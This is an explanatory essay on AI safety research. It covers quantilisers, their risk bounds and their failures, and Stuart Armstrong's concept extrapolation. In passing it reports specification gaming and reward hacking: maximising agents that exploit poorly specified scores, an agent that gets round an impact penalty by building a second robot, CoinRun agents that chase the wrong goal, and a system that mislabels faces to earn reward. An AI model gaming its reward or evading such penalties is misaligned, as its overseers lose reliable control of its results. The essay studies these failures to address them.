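Suppose a careful person would take a disastrous action once in a billion decisions, and q is one in a thousand. The quantiliser's chance of disaster is then at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. It reaches that figure if every disastrous action ranks in the top thousandth. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action causes a disaster every time if that action is disastrous.

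This makes the method robust in the sense that its damage is bounded. Unlike other bounds, this one holds for every possible measure of damage, so nobody has to define harm before using the method. People still have to judge how often the trusted distribution causes harm to know whether 1/q times that rate is acceptable. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score.

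Limiting the search also limits what the system can achieve. Choosing from the best thousandth of options provides about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, since 2^10 is 1,024. If the people whose behavior the distribution describes would find a cure for some disease once in a trillion tries, the system needs a q of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding it. The bound on the probability of the same one-in-a-billion disaster is then 1,000, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

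### When the guarantee stops helping

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Nobody has to inspect the apples, but most of the heap has to be good. If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a hundred decisions, setting q to one in a thousand gives an upper bound of 10 on the probability of disaster, which offers no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

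It is also unclear how to get a good distribution. A network trained to imitate careful experts might give a one-in-a-million chance to something no expert would do. Quantilising could raise that chance to one in a thousand. The bound would still hold relative to the imitation, but not relative to the experts.

What counts as ordinary behaviour can change too. An old objection to systems that settle for good-enough results is that they might build a maximiser and let it do the work. MIRI answered that a quantiliser would avoid this if such delegation were very unlikely under its distribution. That was easier to assume in 2015 than it is now, when people hand tasks to AI agents every day. A distribution based on what people do might now make delegation quite likely.

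Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers also do badly when they act repeatedly. The simplest reason is that small risks add up. A million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, can produce one disaster on average. The problem is worse when actions that are individually harmless cause harm in combination.

Suppose a human trader decides independently each minute whether to sell, and sells one time in ten. Nine sales in a row would crash the market, and the chance that the trader does this in any given nine minutes is (1/10)^9, or one in a billion. A quantiliser with a q of 1/10 chooses each minute from the best tenth of the trader's actions. If selling always scores highest, it sells every minute, and the crash is certain. No single sale does any damage on its own, so a bound applied to each sale separately does not reveal the danger.

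The system could instead rank whole nine-minute sequences and sample from the best tenth of those. The chance of a crash would then be at most one in 100 million, but the system could make only one tenfold selection for the whole period instead of one each minute. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilising to MDPs, a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions, and gives an efficient algorithm for it. It generalises a version for repeated games that assumes the costs are independent. That assumption fails for the market crash, because its cost depends on the combination of sales.

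### Hidden benefits and three games

The derivation above assumed that whatever the definition leaves out can only be bad. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) dropped this assumption. He treated an action's true value as its score plus a hidden part that the designer left out, and required only that the hidden part average no worse than −k over a teacher's demonstrations. In his post *When to use quantilization*, he reasons that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but they shouldn't leave out the ones they often commit themselves.

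If the hidden part is never positive, the expected loss is at most k/q, as before. But suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden value of +10 and half have −10. They average 0, so the demonstrations look adequate. If the score ranks the −10 half higher, a quantiliser with a q of 1/2 loses 10 points on every decision. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, neither does the loss. This matters in practice because good teachers do many useful things they never think to mention.

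Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scoring rules. A car that was meant to drive to a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, and a one-legged robot that was meant to hop forward earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player earned the usual points, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where the ball could bounce for ever. The quantilisers learned to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations.

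In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the score succeeded but performed badly by the true measure, and the quantilisers did better by that measure. They beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and by a substantial margin only when q was 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, so the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is too strong. Pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee, had only 380 demonstrations, and the best tenth of those, 38 games, may be too few to learn from.

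Quantilisers have remained mostly theoretical. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a design people could build. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. Stopping training early also limits the search, and would have helped in one of the 2026 rubric experiments, but it comes with no bound comparable to a quantiliser's.

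### When features come apart

A quantiliser stays close to what people already do, so it is of little use once the world has changed. Stuart Armstrong, who showed how an agent could get around an impact penalty by building a second robot, calls his work on this problem concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he explains that goals rest on features of the world that may stop occurring together. The system should notice when this happens, work out how the old concept could extend to the new situation, and then ask people or act cautiously.

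His toy example is a system that produces pictures of faces. In its training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". The system earns a reward for the happy pictures. Later it learns to change the text without changing the face, which makes two new kinds of picture possible.

| Picture | Reward if the expression matters | Reward if the text matters |
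|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | 1 | 1 |
| Unsmiling, "sad" | 0 | 0 |
| Smiling, "sad" | 1 | 0 |
| Unsmiling, "happy" | 0 | 1 |

The training data fit both columns equally well. A system that detects this can request clarification, or keep to smiling faces marked "happy", which are correct under both columns.

Armstrong's formalism describes such changes in general. In it, a model of the world consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. To compare an old model with a new one, you translate the features of one into those of the other and check whether the distributions agree. For example, the old model may describe a gas by its temperature, pressure and volume, and the new one by its atoms. If all the atoms are alike, the new model reproduces the ideal gas law, and the old concepts carry over. If there are several kinds of atom, the two models may make slightly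 different predictions, which would show that the old law was an approximation.

In the faces example, the old model assigns probability 1/2 to each of the first two rows of the table and 0 to the others. The new model assigns some probability to all four rows, which reveals the split. Armstrong isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking. It can describe any change of concepts, whether extrapolation works or fails.

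### Too many ways to extend a concept

There are usually far more than two candidates to list. Suppose a concept depends on ten yes-or-no features that always matched each other in training. Only two of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations then appeared in training. Each of the other 1,022 could fall inside or outside the concept, so there are 2^1,022 possible extensions. If people knew that just one of the ten features mattered, four well-chosen questions would identify it. Without some assumption of that kind, they would have to classify all 1,022 combinations.

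Armstrong's example uses pictures of one digit above another, in which both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of either 0. He suggests that unlabelled pictures can narrow the choice. The system can learn from many pictures of a 0 above a 1 that one whole digit can change without the other.

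His team published a benchmark based on the faces, and he reports that fairly standard training methods can generate the candidates. They started with pictures because these seemed easiest and hoped to extend the method to agents. Even with the faces, he says, a human judged that only two features were worth considering.

When the right extension remains unclear, he suggests combining the candidates in a way that gives each one diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between two readings of its goal, and the score under each reading is the number of units spent on it. The plain sum of the scores is 10 however the system divides the units. With logarithms, a nine-to-one split gives log 9 + log 1 = log 9, while an even split gives log 5 + log 5 = log 25, which is higher, so the system serves both readings.

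Combining the candidate readings can't work when they are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. The evidence so far also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong, who calls the combination of candidates a placeholder for a full method, would ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it. His answer is sensible, but it relies on knowing that the length of a blockchain is irrelevant to what people want and that a change that switched off everyone's consciousness would be relevant. He grants that people make this distinction using their own judgment. A system would need similar judgment, which is close to what the designers couldn't write down.

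Some concepts can also be extended in more than one legitimate way. "Temperature" once covered both how hot something is and how hot it feels, and science now treats these separately. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. If many Neanderthals were still alive, people would have to decide whether human rights covered them, and studying past uses of the concept more closely wouldn't settle the question.

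### A split that the system misses

None of this helps if the system doesn't notice that the features no longer occur together. In a platform game called CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, they ignored it and ran to the right. The agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres made the same kind of mistake, even though it could observe the negative rewards. Neither system had a routine for checking whether its old goal could now mean two different things.

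A system that fails to detect the split keeps applying its old concept. If the picture-making system has learned to go by the text, it will write "happy" on unsmiling faces and count each one as a success. It has only one candidate, so it has no disagreement to ask about, and combining candidates cautiously makes no difference. The system itself may also have made the first picture in which the two features disagree, in which case there was no earlier example to reveal the split.

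Quantilising could reduce this danger. People seldom write "happy" on a picture of someone frowning, so a system that samples from what people do would seldom do so either. But if one in a hundred pictures made by people were mislabelled this way, and these scored highest because they were the quickest to make, a quantiliser with a q of 1/100 would produce only mislabelled pictures.
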